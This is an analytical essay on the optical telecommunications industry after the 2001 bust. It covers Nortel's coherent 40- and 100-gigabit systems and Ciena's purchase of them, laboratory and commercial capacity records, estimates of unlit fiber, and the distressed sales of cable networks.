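Nortel launched the product on 12 March 2008, two weeks after that year's OFC conference ended, according to Lightwave's *Nortel unveils 40/100G optical system, announces new customers* (2008). Ciena's account places the launch at OFC, but Nortel's event there was a demonstration of 10-, 40- and 100-gigabit signals running side by side over 1,000 kilometers of fiber without dispersion coils. The first two customers, TDC in Denmark and Neos Networks in Britain, both started with 10-gigabit service on the new platform and planned to test 40 gigabits later, so the launch date is not evidence that live 40-gigabit traffic had begun.

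Live traffic at 100 gigabits began on 14 December 2009, when Verizon turned on a link between Paris and Frankfurt. The 893-kilometer route already carried 10-gigabit wavelengths, and Verizon added the new signal without modifying the line. In *Verizon plans more 100G and 40G deployments* (Hardy, 2010), a Verizon network planner said the choice of supplier was simple because Nortel was the first to have a 100-gigabit product for sale and Verizon already had Nortel equipment on that route.

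Verizon described the link as a single channel. Gazettabyte's editor, who saw Nortel's 100-gigabit system a few months later, explains that each channel contained two tones, each carrying 50 gigabits per second. At four bits per symbol, each tone needs 12.5 gigabaud before error correction is added. Nortel had therefore multiplied channel capacity by ten while keeping the symbol rate fairly close to that of the old 10-gigabit signals.

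Nortel was bankrupt by then, having filed for creditor protection in January 2009. Ciena outbid Nokia Siemens Networks for Nortel's optical and Ethernet business and completed the purchase on 19 March 2010 for $773.8 million in cash, according to Lightwave's *Ciena closes Nortel acquisition* (2010). Converge Digest reports that the business had revenue of about $1.36 billion in 2008, so Ciena paid about 57 cents per dollar of 2008 sales. Ciena also hired 1,400 former Nortel workers in Canada, according to IT World Canada's *Ciena closes Nortel optical sale*.

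Keeping the engineers together may have helped the technology survive the bankruptcy. DiPerna, Roberts and the head of modem development kept designing new versions of the same chip for Ciena, and by 2019 they had worked together for over 30 years.

### Earlier research and rival teams

Coherent detection was already an old idea when Nortel took it up. Researchers worked on it intensively in the 1980s because it can pick up very weak signals, which would have let carriers place repeaters farther apart. According to *History of Coherent Optical Communications* (Iwashita, 2016), one such system, meant for undersea cables, reached commercial testing in 1990. Optical amplifiers then offered the same benefit more simply. The early receivers were also impractical because they had to control the light's phase and polarization with delicate optical devices instead of correcting them afterward by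 calculation. In January 2005, five months before Nortel unveiled its transmitter chip, Chapman (2005) wrote in *Developments and future directions in optical-fibre communications* that coherent detection looked like a dead end for research.

Others had already thought of correcting the light digitally. Rasmussen and colleagues trace digital coherent receivers to the early 1990s and cite a 1992 paper by F. Derr on a design with four phase states. In December 2002, Michael Taylor applied for a US patent on a receiver with a local laser, fast converters and digital processing, the main elements of Nortel's later receiver. The Chinese system maker Huawei owned the European version of the patent by the time it was granted.

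Nortel led in making the receiver work at full speed, while most other teams recorded short bursts of signal and processed them later in software. *Coherent optical communication* (Pfau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2008), published in the same issue of *Optics Express* as Nortel's 40-gigabit measurements, described a real-time receiver that ran at 1.4 gigabits per second. Rasmussen and colleagues at Fujitsu tested theirs at 1 gigabit per second. It performed within 1 decibel of the theoretical limit, so the methods weren't unique to Nortel. The Japanese carrier NTT claims in *NTT Technical Review* (2020) that it triggered the move to digital coherent systems.

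Some companies reached 40 gigabits without coherent receivers. *Vendors align technologies to 40G strategies* (Hardy, 2007) reports that Verizon had a 40-gigabit link between New York and Washington by March 2007, a year before Nortel's launch. These systems encoded data in the light's phase in other ways, which ordinary detectors can read with an extra optical part. Nortel's representatives exaggerated in 2008 when they said that competing 40-gigabit systems required new cables. StrataLight was selling equipment that plugged into 10-gigabit networks, and *Field verification of 40G DPSK upgrade in a legacy 10G network* (Kamalov and Zhao, 2010) describes such an upgrade on a 1,200-kilometer line.

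Nortel's advantage was greatest on poor fiber. Roberts said in *40 Gb/s, 100 Gb/s and Beyond* that carriers were finding a lot of polarization-mode dispersion (PMD) in cables they had already installed. He told Gazettabyte that a coherent receiver would work anywhere a 10-gigabit signal did.

### Whether the bust caused the invention

Ciena's account implies that the bust forced Nortel's engineers to invent something better. McCarthy, a doctoral student in Ireland with no obvious reason to favor Nortel, makes a similar but more modest claim. She writes that the downturn delayed 40-gigabit systems, and that the delay gave electronics time to catch up with 10-gigabit signals and encouraged research on digital correction.

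The engineers' story is a believable explanation of why Nortel changed direction, but a much weaker one of why the technology exists. Derr's paper came out nearly a decade before the bust. Taylor applied for his patent after the bust, but the patent describes the invention as a way to combine the advantages of two older kinds of coherent receiver, and that reasoning doesn't depend on carriers being short of money.

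Rasmussen and colleagues give four reasons why coherent receivers came back: 100-gigabit signals needed more sensitive receivers, those signals needed stronger correction of distortion, laser drift matters less at high speed, and CMOS, the standard type of silicon chip, had progressed rapidly. They don't list the bust as a reason. Li (2009), in *Recent advances in coherent optical communication*, also credits digital signal processing with reviving the field.

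Figures from Wilson and from Roberts, in *The Flexibility of Coherent Optical Transceivers*, show how much the chips improved. A smaller number of nanometers means a newer manufacturing process.

| Chip | Process | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nortel's 10-gigabit transmitter (2005) | 130 nanometers | 6 trillion |
| Ciena's WaveLogic 3 receiver, for up to 200 gigabits (2013) | 32 nanometers | 70 trillion |
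| Ciena's WaveLogic 6 Extreme, for up to 1,600 gigabits (2024) | 3 nanometers | 1,600 trillion |

Optical companies paid engineers to design these chips, but they didn't pay for most of the progress in manufacturing. They bought too few chips to do so, as a rough calculation shows. By March 2008 carriers had installed only a few thousand 40-gigabit ports of any kind, according to eWeek. A 300-millimeter silicon wafer holds about 270 chips the size of Nortel's receiver, so 19 wafers could have supplied 5,000 ports with one such chip each, if every chip worked. A large chip factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. Makers of computers, phones and game consoles bought most of that output and so paid for each new process, even during the telecom slump.

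Probably no one could have sold a 40-gigabit digital coherent receiver in 2001, however much carriers wanted one, because Nortel's converters were barely possible even in 2006. The 2005 chip used a variant of CMOS with some faster transistors added. The bust held back demand for 40-gigabit systems while the chips weren't ready. A few months before Nortel's launch, *Can 100Gbps wavelengths be deployed using 10Gbps rules?* (Saunders, 2007) described the 40-gigabit market as just beginning to take off.

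If the boom had lasted, Nortel might have sold its original 40-gigabit line in 2002 or 2003, and carriers would have spent heavily on new fiber and optical devices to correct dispersion. But Rasmussen and colleagues write that such devices reach their limits at 100 gigabits per second, so the industry would still have needed digital correction for its next step. The bust probably brought digital correction to market a few years sooner than a longer boom would have, and it led carriers to use the technology first to upgrade old lines.

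Better silicon can't explain why Nortel was first, since its rivals could order chips from the same kinds of factories. The bust may have mattered more, because it pushed Nortel to abandon its original plan in 2001, while some competitors kept refining ordinary 40-gigabit systems and had products they wanted to protect. But Nortel had also been early with 10 gigabits in 1995, when business was good, and Seb Savory, a former colleague of Roberts, sees the same willingness to gamble in both projects.

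## Whether optical progress slowed after 2001

Nortel was selling 10 gigabits per second on each wavelength in 1995 and 40 gigabits in 2008. Two dates like these give an average growth rate:

yearly growth = (later figure ÷ earlier figure)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

Speed rose fourfold in the 13 years to 2008, a compound rate of about 11% a year. Ciena, which bought the product line, reached 400 gigabits in 2017, a tenfold rise in nine years, or about 29% a year. On these figures, progress looks slow until 2008 and fast afterward.

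This result depends heavily on the choice of dates. Growth averages 18% a year, not 11%, if measured from 1995 to December 2009, when Verizon began using Nortel's 100-gigabit system. It averages 19% from 1995 to Ciena's 1,600-gigabit chip of 2024. *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Optics & Photonics News, 2015) reports that commercial speeds per wavelength rose steadily across the industry at around 20% a year. Nortel also made no progress on this measure during the boom years of 1995 to 2000, and rivals had 40-gigabit products on the market before Nortel did.

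Speed per wavelength also leaves out price and the number of wavelengths. During the boom, the maximum number of wavelengths in a 2.5-gigabit system rose from 8 in 1997 to 160 in 2000, according to Laser Focus World's *DWDM to permeate networks from access to ultralong-haul*, so capacity grew 20-fold with no increase in speed. More recently, speed per wavelength has overstated the growth in capacity. A 400-gigabit signal fits in 75 gigahertz of spectrum, but an 800-gigabit signal needs 150 gigahertz, according to Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change*. Doubling the speed therefore halves the number of wavelengths that fit, and the fiber carries no more than before.

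### Laboratory records

The records for standard fiber, which has a single light-carrying core, show a clear stall after March 2001.

| Date | Record, terabits per second | Laboratory | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | 1 | Several | |
| March 2001 | 10.9 | NEC | 61% |
| September 2006 | 14 | NTT | 5% |
| March 2010 | 69.1 | NTT | 58% |
| March 2011 | 101.7 | NEC | 47% |
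| March 2024 | 402 | NICT | 11% |
| March 2026 | 450 | NICT | 6% |

The Japanese electronics company NEC nearly doubled the single-fiber transmission record to 6.4 terabits per second in September 2000, according to Compound Semiconductor's *NEC Sets High-Density DWDM Transmission Capacity Record*. MIT Technology Review's *Fiber Crosses the 10-Trillion-Bit Barrier* describes how NEC reached 10.9 terabits with 273 wavelengths six months later. Alcatel passed 10 terabits at the same time. The record then stood for five and a half years, until NTT's *14 Tbps over a Single Optical Fiber* (2006) reported 14 terabits. If the record had kept growing at the earlier rate of 61% a year, it would have reached about 150 terabits by then.

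Progress resumed quickly. Alcatel-Lucent reached 25.6 terabits per second in 2007, according to *Record 25.6 Tb/s Reported*. NTT's *World Record 69-Terabit Capacity for Optical Transmission over a Single Optical Fiber* (2010) reported 69.1 terabits per second, about twice the previous best, and NEC passed 100 terabits per second a year later.

Growth has been slow again since 2011. *World Record* (2026) describes the latest record, set by Japan's national communications laboratory (NICT) and its partners over fiber already installed under London. The record rate is an estimate that assumes ideal error correction.

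Laboratory progress seems to have been slowing before the bust. *High-Capacity Lightwave Transmission Experiments* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that capacity had recently been growing by more than 4 decibels a year, or about 2.5-fold, much faster than the 61% a year between 1996 and 2001. Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues (2016), in *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch*, find that growth surged from 1987 to 1995 and reached a minimum around 2001. They smoothed their figures over at least two years, so the minimum could easily have come a year earlier or later.

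The long-run average growth rate hides the stall. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (2013) reports that laboratory capacity grew roughly tenfold every four years, or 78% a year, over several decades. If that rate had held from 2001 to 2011, the record would have risen to about 3,400 terabits instead of 101.7.

Fibers with several cores have reached much higher capacities. NTT and its partners sent 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second through a 12-core fiber in 2012, and NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles* (2023) reports 22.9 petabits per second. These results belong in a separate series because a carrier would have to lay new cable to use them.

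### Capacity of products on sale

The best commercial systems followed a similar course, though their stall lasted longer.

| Period | Most capacity on one fiber, terabits per second | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2001 | 0.04 to 1.6 | 109% |
| 2001 to 2009 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 9% |
| 2009 to 2016 | 3.2 to 70 | 55% |
| 2016 to 2026 | 70 to about 100 | 4% |

The 2001 figure comes from The Kurzweil Library's *Fiber Crosses the 10-Trillion-Bit Barrier* (2001). Peter Winzer of Bell Labs gives the 2016 figure and writes that commercial capacity doubled every year for about five years during the boom. The last figure, about 100 terabits, is a limit for commercial systems on standard fiber rather than the capacity of a particular product. It comes from an engineer quoted in 周's *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录* (2026).

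The 9% growth rate for 2001 to 2009 probably understates progress. Erbium amplifiers work in two neighboring ranges of wavelengths, the C band and the L band. A 1.6-terabit system with 160 wavelengths would have needed both, while the 2009 systems could fit their 80 wavelengths into one. Capacity per unit of spectrum would then have risen fourfold over those eight years, or 19% a year.

Other series use typical products instead of the best ones. *Evolution of Fiber-Optic Transmission and Networking toward the 5G Era* (Liu, 2019) gives a capacity of 8 terabits for 2013, 16 for 2016 and 32 for 2019, which is growth of 26% a year. Part of the last doubling came from an amplifier with 50% more bandwidth. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that capacity rose 10,000-fold over three decades but only tenfold in the last of them, so average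 growth fell from 41% a year in the first two decades to 26% in the third.

In Gazettabyte's *Optical transmission's era of rapid capacity growth*, Ciena's Kim Roberts describes the same years in nearly the opposite way, calling growth gradual from 1995 to 2006 and rapid afterward. He was looking at how many bits per second fit into each hertz of spectrum. A 10-gigabit signal in a 200-gigahertz slot carries 0.05 bits per second per hertz, and narrowing the slot to 50 gigahertz raises this only to 0.2. Putting 100 gigabits in the 50-gigahertz slot raises it to 2. Most of the absolute gain therefore came after the bust, even though total capacity had grown faster in percentage terms during the boom.

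Carriers also took time to install equipment they could already buy. Laser Focus World's *OFC postdeadline highlights include 100 Tbit fiber transmission* reports that Verizon announced its first three 100-gigabit channels on US long-distance routes in March 2011. This was more than a year after its link between Paris and Frankfurt.

### Price per unit of capacity

Price matters most for the comparison with AI hardware, but it has the weakest evidence. *Growth in the "New Economy"* covers US bandwidth prices only for the 1990s, and no public series of equipment prices seems to span the bust.

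Sales and traffic figures allow a crude estimate of how fast component costs fell. Component makers sold $6.85 billion of parts in 2000 and $5.6 billion in 2010. According to *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (2010), US network traffic grew by close to 60% a year over that decade, or about 110-fold in total. If the capacity carriers bought each year grew as fast as traffic, the component cost per unit of capacity fell by about 39% a year.

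That is probably too high, because carriers met some of the growth with equipment they already owned. Worldwide sales are also a poor match for US traffic. But if yearly purchases of capacity grew only tenfold, the cost per unit still fell by 22% a year. Component makers could lower prices without raising top speeds, for instance by making the same 10-gigabit parts more cheaply in Asia.

Price-performance very likely kept improving after 2001. It is much harder to say whether it improved more slowly than in the 1990s, because the same estimate for that decade would need figures on capacity purchases that nobody seems to have published.

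### Patents and the delay before they appear

US optoelectronics patent counts rose through the worst of the bust. Lightwave's *Intellectual property slowdown?* (2002) reports about 850 patents in 2001, 10% more than in 2000. Growth had averaged 12% a year since 1980. Lightwave's *Does the U.S. have a weakening will to create?* (2003) gives 839 for 2001 and 945 for 2002, a rise of 13%.

These counts mostly reflect work that companies did during the boom. Patents issued in 2002 had waited an average of 874 days for approval. One issued at the end of November 2002 would typically have been filed in July 2000, around the peak of JDS Uniphase's market value, and the research behind it would be older. Applications filed in 2002, after the first big research layoffs, would on average have become patents between May 2004 and May 2005. Lightwave's columnist was surprised that the recession hadn't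 yet reduced the numbers, but the waiting times he reported explain why. His counts stop in 2002, which is too early to show any fall.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing replaced Lucent at the top of the 2002 list, and the columnist concluded that American firms no longer led optoelectronics research. The patent counts only weakly support this conclusion. Taiwan Semiconductor makes computer chips, and the survey included patents on semiconductor manufacturing. Only 164 of the 951 patents sampled were in the class for optical waveguides, which includes fiber. The leading Asian companies also got their patents in less than 650 days, at least seven months sooner than average, so their recent work appeared in the counts earlier.

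### Three explanations for the slowdown

Companies may have stopped making progress because they lost the revenue that paid for research, because carriers had no use for more capacity, or because existing techniques had reached their limits. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

| Explanation | Laboratory records | Products on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Stall after research cuts and recover after sales do | Stall somewhat later and recover last |
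| Lack of demand | Continue for a while, since a record needs no buyer | Stall at once and recover when networks fill up |
| Technical limits | Stall when the amplifiers' spectrum is full, whatever sales are doing | Keep growing until they approach the laboratory limit |

Lost revenue is the explanation for the stall that fits the timing worst. Laboratory records were rising quickly again by 2007, but component sales didn't return to their 2000 level until about 2012. By then NEC had passed 100 terabits per second, and the first 100-gigabit link was several years old. Research cuts could still have prolonged the stall, because fewer teams were trying to break the record.

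Technical limits explain the laboratory stall better. Capacity depends on two quantities:

capacity = width of spectrum × bits per second in each hertz

| Experiment | Spectrum, terahertz | Bits per second per hertz | Capacity, terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcatel, 2001 | 8 | 1.28 | 10.2 |
| NTT, 2006 | 7 | 2.0 | 14 |
| NICT, 2026 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 450 |

During the boom, engineers raised capacity largely by adding more wavelengths within the amplifiers' spectrum. By March 2001 they had nearly filled that spectrum. *10.2 Tbit/s (256x42.7 Gbit/s PDM/WDM) transmission over 100 km TeraLight fiber* (2001) describes an Alcatel experiment that filled both erbium bands and used both polarizations of the light. NEC added a third amplifier containing thulium. To go much further, researchers needed signals that carried more bits in the same spectrum. The 2006 record used about an eighth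 less spectrum than Alcatel's experiment.

A different limit accounts for much of the slow growth since 2011. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that noise limits how much information a channel can carry without errors. In simplified form, for each polarization:

bits per second per hertz = log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A signal 316 times as strong as the noise can carry 8.3 bits per second per hertz. Doubling that rate requires a signal 100,000 times as strong as the noise. But a stronger signal also distorts itself in fiber, so raising the power soon lowers the rate. Winzer calculates that doubling the rate by improving the fiber would require a loss of only 0.0005 decibels per kilometer, about 300 times less than in the best fiber of 2016.

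Systems in 2001 were far from this limit. The limit has since held back progress for longer than the telecom bust did, while traffic was growing and investment hadn't collapsed.

Lack of demand seems the best explanation for the stall in products. US network traffic was about 20 terabits per second in 2010, according to *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks*. If it had grown 60% a year, it would have been about 0.3 terabits per second in 2001. A single 1.6-terabit system could have carried about five times that much. No carrier would send a whole country's traffic down one route, but the comparison gives some idea of how far equipment capacity exceeded traffic.

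Robert Tkach of Bell Labs makes the same argument in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010). He blames the loss of interest in long-distance optics largely on systems that could each carry about as much as the total network traffic, and writes that they were only then filling up. According to Converge Digest's *NTT Sets Optical Record*, the core of NTT's network still ran at about 1 terabit in 2006. The best product of 2001 could carry more. Growth in the world's installed fiber also slowed, from 30% a year before 2000 to 15% a year after, according to figures that Winzer cites.

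The delay between laboratory results and products also fits this explanation. Products passed 1 terabit by 2001, about five years after laboratories did. Alferness puts commercial networks at about 10 terabits around 2013, 12 years after the first laboratory results at that level. The delay for 70 terabits was only six years. Weak demand probably doesn't fully explain the 12-year delay, because the 2001 experiments covered only about 100 kilometers and would have been expensive to copy. The 10-terabit products that carriers eventually bought used coherent receivers instead.

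Demand was healthy in some parts of the market before 2010. Optics & Photonics News reports that by about 2005 the speed of optical links was already limiting the speed of connections between routers, the machines that direct internet traffic.

### Japan, undersea cables and data centers

Japanese laboratories offer a partial test of whether lost revenue caused the stall, because NEC and NTT depended less on North American equipment orders than JDS Uniphase did. NEC also made computers and chips, and NTT was a carrier with millions of telephone customers. If cuts at North American firms had been the main cause of the stall, NEC or NTT should have broken the record in 2002 or 2003.

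NTT eventually broke the record, but it needed new technology to do so. According to Laser Focus World's *Hybrid integration enables 14 Tbit/s transmission over 160 km of optical fiber* (2006), NTT's amplifier covered 1.75 times as much spectrum as a conventional one, so NTT didn't have to split the signal between two or three amplifiers. The comparison is evidence against lost revenue as the main cause, but it isn't a clean experiment, because NEC sold equipment abroad and suffered from the slump there, and NTT had no pressing need for 10 terabits on one fiber.

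Undersea cables contain few fibers and are very expensive to replace, so their owners have a strong reason to increase the capacity of each fiber. In 2001 Alcatel sent 3 terabits per second across 7,380 kilometers in the laboratory. By 2016 NEC had reached 34.9 terabits per second over more than 6,300 kilometers, according to Converge Digest's *NEC Carries Record 34.9 Tbps over 6,300km* (2016). Growth over those 15 years averaged 18% a year, though we can't tell from two dates whether it paused in between. Among commercial systems, Alferness reports that the first transatlantic WDM system carried 40 gigabits per second and that transoceanic systems had reached about 4 terabits per second by around 2013.

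Undersea companies overbuilt as badly as carriers on land, so these figures do little to show whether any slowdown came from lack of demand or from technical limits. They do show how much capacity records leave out by ignoring distance. NTT's 2010 record of 69.1 terabits per second covered only 240 kilometers, so its capacity multiplied by distance was about 16,600 terabit-kilometers per second, compared with about 22,000 for Alcatel's 2001 result.

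Data centers provide the most useful comparison, because demand there kept growing. *ON2020* (Winzer, Collings and Liu, 2018) reports that data-center traffic grew 73% a year and switch-chip capacity grew 41%. The speed of each data lane grew only 22% a year, about the same rate as the speed of each wavelength in long-distance networks. Since data-center operators wanted more speed, this suggests that the devices themselves improve at around 20% a year even when demand is strong.

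Ethernet, the standard for most links inside data centers, also improved more slowly after 2002. Its top speed rose from 1 to 10 gigabits per second between 1998 and 2002, or 78% a year, but took until 2010 to reach 100 gigabits, or 33% a year. The bust could still have caused some of this slowdown, because many component makers supplied both telecom companies and data centers.

### How much of the slowdown the bust explains

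Later growth gives a rough estimate of the delay in products. Typical products improved by 26% a year between 2013 and 2019. If the best system had improved at that rate from 2001, it would have carried about 10 terabits in 2009 instead of 3.2, and it would have reached 3.2 terabits five years sooner. Measured by capacity per unit of spectrum, the delay is only two years.

The boom's growth of 109% a year could not have lasted, because it came mostly from filling empty spectrum, and little was left by 2001. Using that rate as the baseline would make the delay look far longer.

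Two to five years is therefore a reasonable upper range for how long the bust delayed gains in product capacity, and the actual delay was probably shorter. Nortel's fast converters barely worked in 2006, so a large jump before then was unlikely. Carriers that already owned several times the capacity they needed would have bought fewer new systems even if their lenders had kept lending. That part of the delay came from overbuilding during the boom, so a gentler end to the boom would not have prevented it.

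The bust explains less of the stall in laboratory records. Growth had slowed before 2001, researchers in Japan and Europe stalled at the same level, and records rose again while the industry was still short of money. Research cuts may have delayed the 2006 record by a year or two, but we can't tell from these series.

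## What became of unlit fiber, idle factories and shelved designs

In June 2001 the Deseret News reported, without giving a source, that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. Other estimates from 2001 to 2003 put the share in use at anywhere from 1% to 35%. Carriers had far more fiber than they needed, but these estimates measured different things, and people who repeated them rarely said what each one measured.

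### Where the estimates came from

Much of the confusion about how much fiber was lit goes back to a March 2001 report by the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank estimated that US carriers had lit 35% of their fiber and that traffic filled an average of 3% of their capacity (Hardy, 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?*). People then mixed up the two figures. A guess that carriers had lit 5% of their fiber sounded reasonable because it was close to 3%, although Merrill Lynch had estimated 35%.

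A figure of 2.7% for 2002 still appeared two decades later in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators that includes Magorian (2023). It may be the unrounded form of Merrill Lynch's estimate, which Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* gives as less than 3%.

Correct figures for how much of a fiber route is in use can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a carrier has lit 35 of the 100 fibers on a route. The equipment on each lit fiber has room for 40 wavelengths, but the carrier has bought lasers for only ten. On average, traffic fills a tenth of the capacity of those ten wavelengths.

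| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fibers lit | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |
| Lit capacity in use | Given | 10% |
| Possible capacity lit | 35% × 10 ÷ 40 | 8.75% |
| Possible capacity in use | 8.75% × 10% | 0.9% |

The lowest published estimates measured use as a share of possible capacity. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers had lit 10% of the channels on the 10% of fibers that carried traffic, or 1% of what all the fiber could carry, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). Estimates of the share of fibers lit still ranged from TeleGeography's 10% to 20% in Channel Futures (2001) and 35% from Merrill Lynch. Carriers kept their data secret, and the researchers probably counted different routes.

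Some unlit fiber is normal. *Fiber Deployment Update* (Kraushaar, 1996), a survey for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reports that AT&T had lit 47% of its long-distance fiber at the end of 1995 and Sprint 77%. Merrill Lynch's 35% is not far below AT&T's share, but it applied to far more fiber. Long-distance carriers owned about 2.8 million miles of fiber in 1995, and figures in Laser Focus World imply that US long-distance networks had about 24 million miles by the end of 2001. If carriers had lit 35% of that, they were using three times as much fiber as they had owned six years earlier, and each strand could carry much more.

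### The shortage that never came

Companies that sold fiber argued that carriers would soon run out of capacity. Merrill Lynch's updated estimate was that traffic filled 10.7% of capacity in 2002. OFS Fitel, formerly Lucent's fiber business, assumed that peak data traffic was ten times the average, so it multiplied the estimate by ten and got 107%, which implied a shortage that winter.

The argument depended almost entirely on the ratio of peak to average traffic. Merrill Lynch thought the peak was five or six times the average, which would put peak traffic at 54–64% of capacity. Laser Focus World puts internet peaks at three to four times the average, or 32–43% of capacity. Network planners usually add capacity when peaks reach 70%. RHK estimated that at the end of 2002, traffic was only 5–15% of the capacity carriers had fully equipped on the main internet links.

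The consulting firm TeleChoice had a better argument. It compared lit capacity with expected peak demand on 22 routes between large American cities, and found that demand would reach at least 70% of capacity on 14 of them. The study wasn't neutral, because the carrier Williams paid for part of it. But carriers can be short of lit capacity on a route where most of their fiber is unlit, and they then need lasers rather than more cable. TeleChoice went too far in suggesting that carriers could use up the unlit fiber by 2004. About a decade later, Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reported that much of the old capacity was still unlit, though nobody knew how much.

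### Why unlit fiber keeps well

Most of the cost of laying a cable comes from obtaining a route and digging the trench. Extra strands add little to this, so carriers put up to 432 in a cable. An unlit strand also costs almost nothing to keep if others in the same cable are in use, because the carrier has to maintain the cable anyway. Engineers designed the fiber to last 25 to 30 years.

The equipment at the ends of the fiber ages much faster, but carriers don't have to buy it until they have customers. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports that Qwest told US regulators that lighting fiber costs one to two times as much as laying it. Qwest wanted to reassure investors that rivals' unlit fiber was no threat, so it had reason to choose a high figure. If the figure was right, a carrier that stops after laying the fiber postpones half to two-thirds of the total cost. It can also buy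 better equipment later than existed when it dug the trench, an advantage Kraushaar pointed out before the boom.

In the 2023 thread, Odlyzko shared his impression that carriers never lit much of the fiber they laid around 2000, because better fiber came on the market. They had often laid four ducts and filled only one, and in some cases they later pulled newer fiber through the empty ones. Magorian replied that most of the old long-distance fiber was a standard type that should still work. Both could be right, since a carrier might prefer new fiber even where the old fiber works. Neither had figures, but the ducts may have been more useful than some of the original fiber.

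In cities, unlit fiber could be just as durable but useless to a nearby office that had no connection to it. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) quotes the manager of a fiber company that used to connect buildings first and look for customers afterward. At 2002 prices, such a connection could take many years to pay for itself.

### Prices and bankruptcy sales

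Fiber remained useful, but its price fell. The price of capacity between major American and European cities dropped about 70% in each of three years, according to Mark (2002), in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*. That compounds to a 97% drop. A 155-megabit circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002. The price of a New York–London contract fell sixfold in 2001, according to Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*.

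The price of fiber itself fell more slowly. Qwest estimated that leasing a single fiber line cost $5,000 a mile in 1997 and $1,200 in 2001, a fall of about 30% a year. The difference makes sense because better equipment was also lowering the cost of sending a bit through each fiber.

Owners who had borrowed to build whole networks lost nearly everything. Tyco, an American conglomerate, sold a global network to VSNL, an Indian carrier now called Tata Communications (Le Maistre, *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*). The 360atlantic price below comes from a BusinessWeek article that a reader copied under Le Maistre's report, and the price for PC-1, a cable between Japan and the United States, comes from Converge Digest.

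| Network | Cost or earlier value | Sale price | Price per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360atlantic (2003) | $770 million (value) | $17 million | 2 cents |
| PC-1 (2003) | Over $1.35 billion (cost) | $63 million | Under 5 cents |
| Tyco's global network (2004) | About $3 billion (estimated cost) | $130 million | 4 cents |

A court approved the sale of PC-1, but the deal seems to have fallen through. Converge Digest reports that the cable's owner left bankruptcy in January 2006 after converting more than $650 million of debt into shares.

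Global Crossing's creditors did about as badly. CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* reports that two Asian companies paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized business, valuing the whole business at about $407 million. Creditors received the other 38.5%, worth about $157 million at that price, and $500 million in cash and notes. Together, these came to roughly 5 cents per dollar of the company's $12.4 billion debt.

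Sales of American-owned international networks were probably among the worst. Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price* cites an OECD official who said that about $30 billion of these networks had sold for $4 billion, or 13 cents on the dollar.

Bankruptcy wiped out the debt but left the cables in place. A buyer that paid 4 cents on the dollar could make money at prices that would have ruined the builder, as long as it covered its running costs. Those costs could still be high for undersea cables, and TeleGeography's Alan Mauldin warned at the time that VSNL might not profit from its bargain.

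Some buyers did well. The new owner of 360atlantic renamed it Hibernia, and in 2016 the network company GTT agreed to buy the business for $590 million (GTT, 2016). Subtracting the $300 million that Hibernia had spent on a newer cable leaves 17 times what the old cable had sold for, though Hibernia had invested in other assets too. Zayo, an American fiber company, bought the US network of 360networks for $345 million in 2011, according to Lexpert. NTT agreed to buy PC-1 in 2009.

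On land, much of the later demand for unlit fiber came from organizations that wanted to run their own links. The share of American academic institutions using it to reach their internet providers rose from 29% in fiscal 2005 to 47% in fiscal 2011. By 2013 wireless companies were buying it to connect cell sites. Some of this fiber was surely new, and carriers were reluctant to lease out the old strands because a customer with its own fiber can add capacity without paying the carrier more and may become a competitor.

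### One fiber pair, lit twice

Carriers could also get far more out of old fiber once they had coherent receivers, which correct distortion digitally. In 2002 the carrier Broadwing had just finished a network with room for 80 wavelengths of 10 gigabits per second on each fiber. A pair of such fibers, one for each direction, could carry:

80 × 10 = 800 gigabits per second each way

Early coherent equipment put 100 gigabits in a slot of the same width:

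80 × 100 = 8,000 gigabits per second each way

Suppose a carrier owns a cable with 48 fiber pairs and needs 100 gigabits per second in 2001. It lights one pair and has about 38 terabits per second of spare capacity. Over the next ten years its traffic grows 110-fold, about as much as estimates suggest for US networks between 2000 and 2010, so it needs 11 terabits per second. That would fill 14 pairs with the old equipment but takes only two with coherent equipment. The other 46 pairs are still unlit, and the cable's spare capacity has grown almost tenfold, to about 373 terabits per second.

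In 2002 many people in the industry expected new equipment to push carriers off the fiber they were using. An OFS Fitel manager told Hardy that a move to 40 gigabits per second would probably strand older fiber. Broadwing's head of network planning thought a new technology would move him to fresh fibers before he had filled the 80 channels on his first ones. Equipment did change before the fibers filled up, but coherent receivers let carriers keep using the old fiber.

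In early 2003, carriers had lit 2.7 of a possible 12.3 terabits per second of undersea capacity across the Atlantic, or 22%. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2012* (2012) shows that lit capacity rose from 7.5 terabits per second in 2007 to 16 in 2011, entirely through upgrades to existing cables. The 2011 figure exceeded the total potential estimated in early 2003, although that estimate may have left out a large cable that opened later that year. Yet in 2015 carriers were still using only about 20% of the potential capacity between New York and London, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*.

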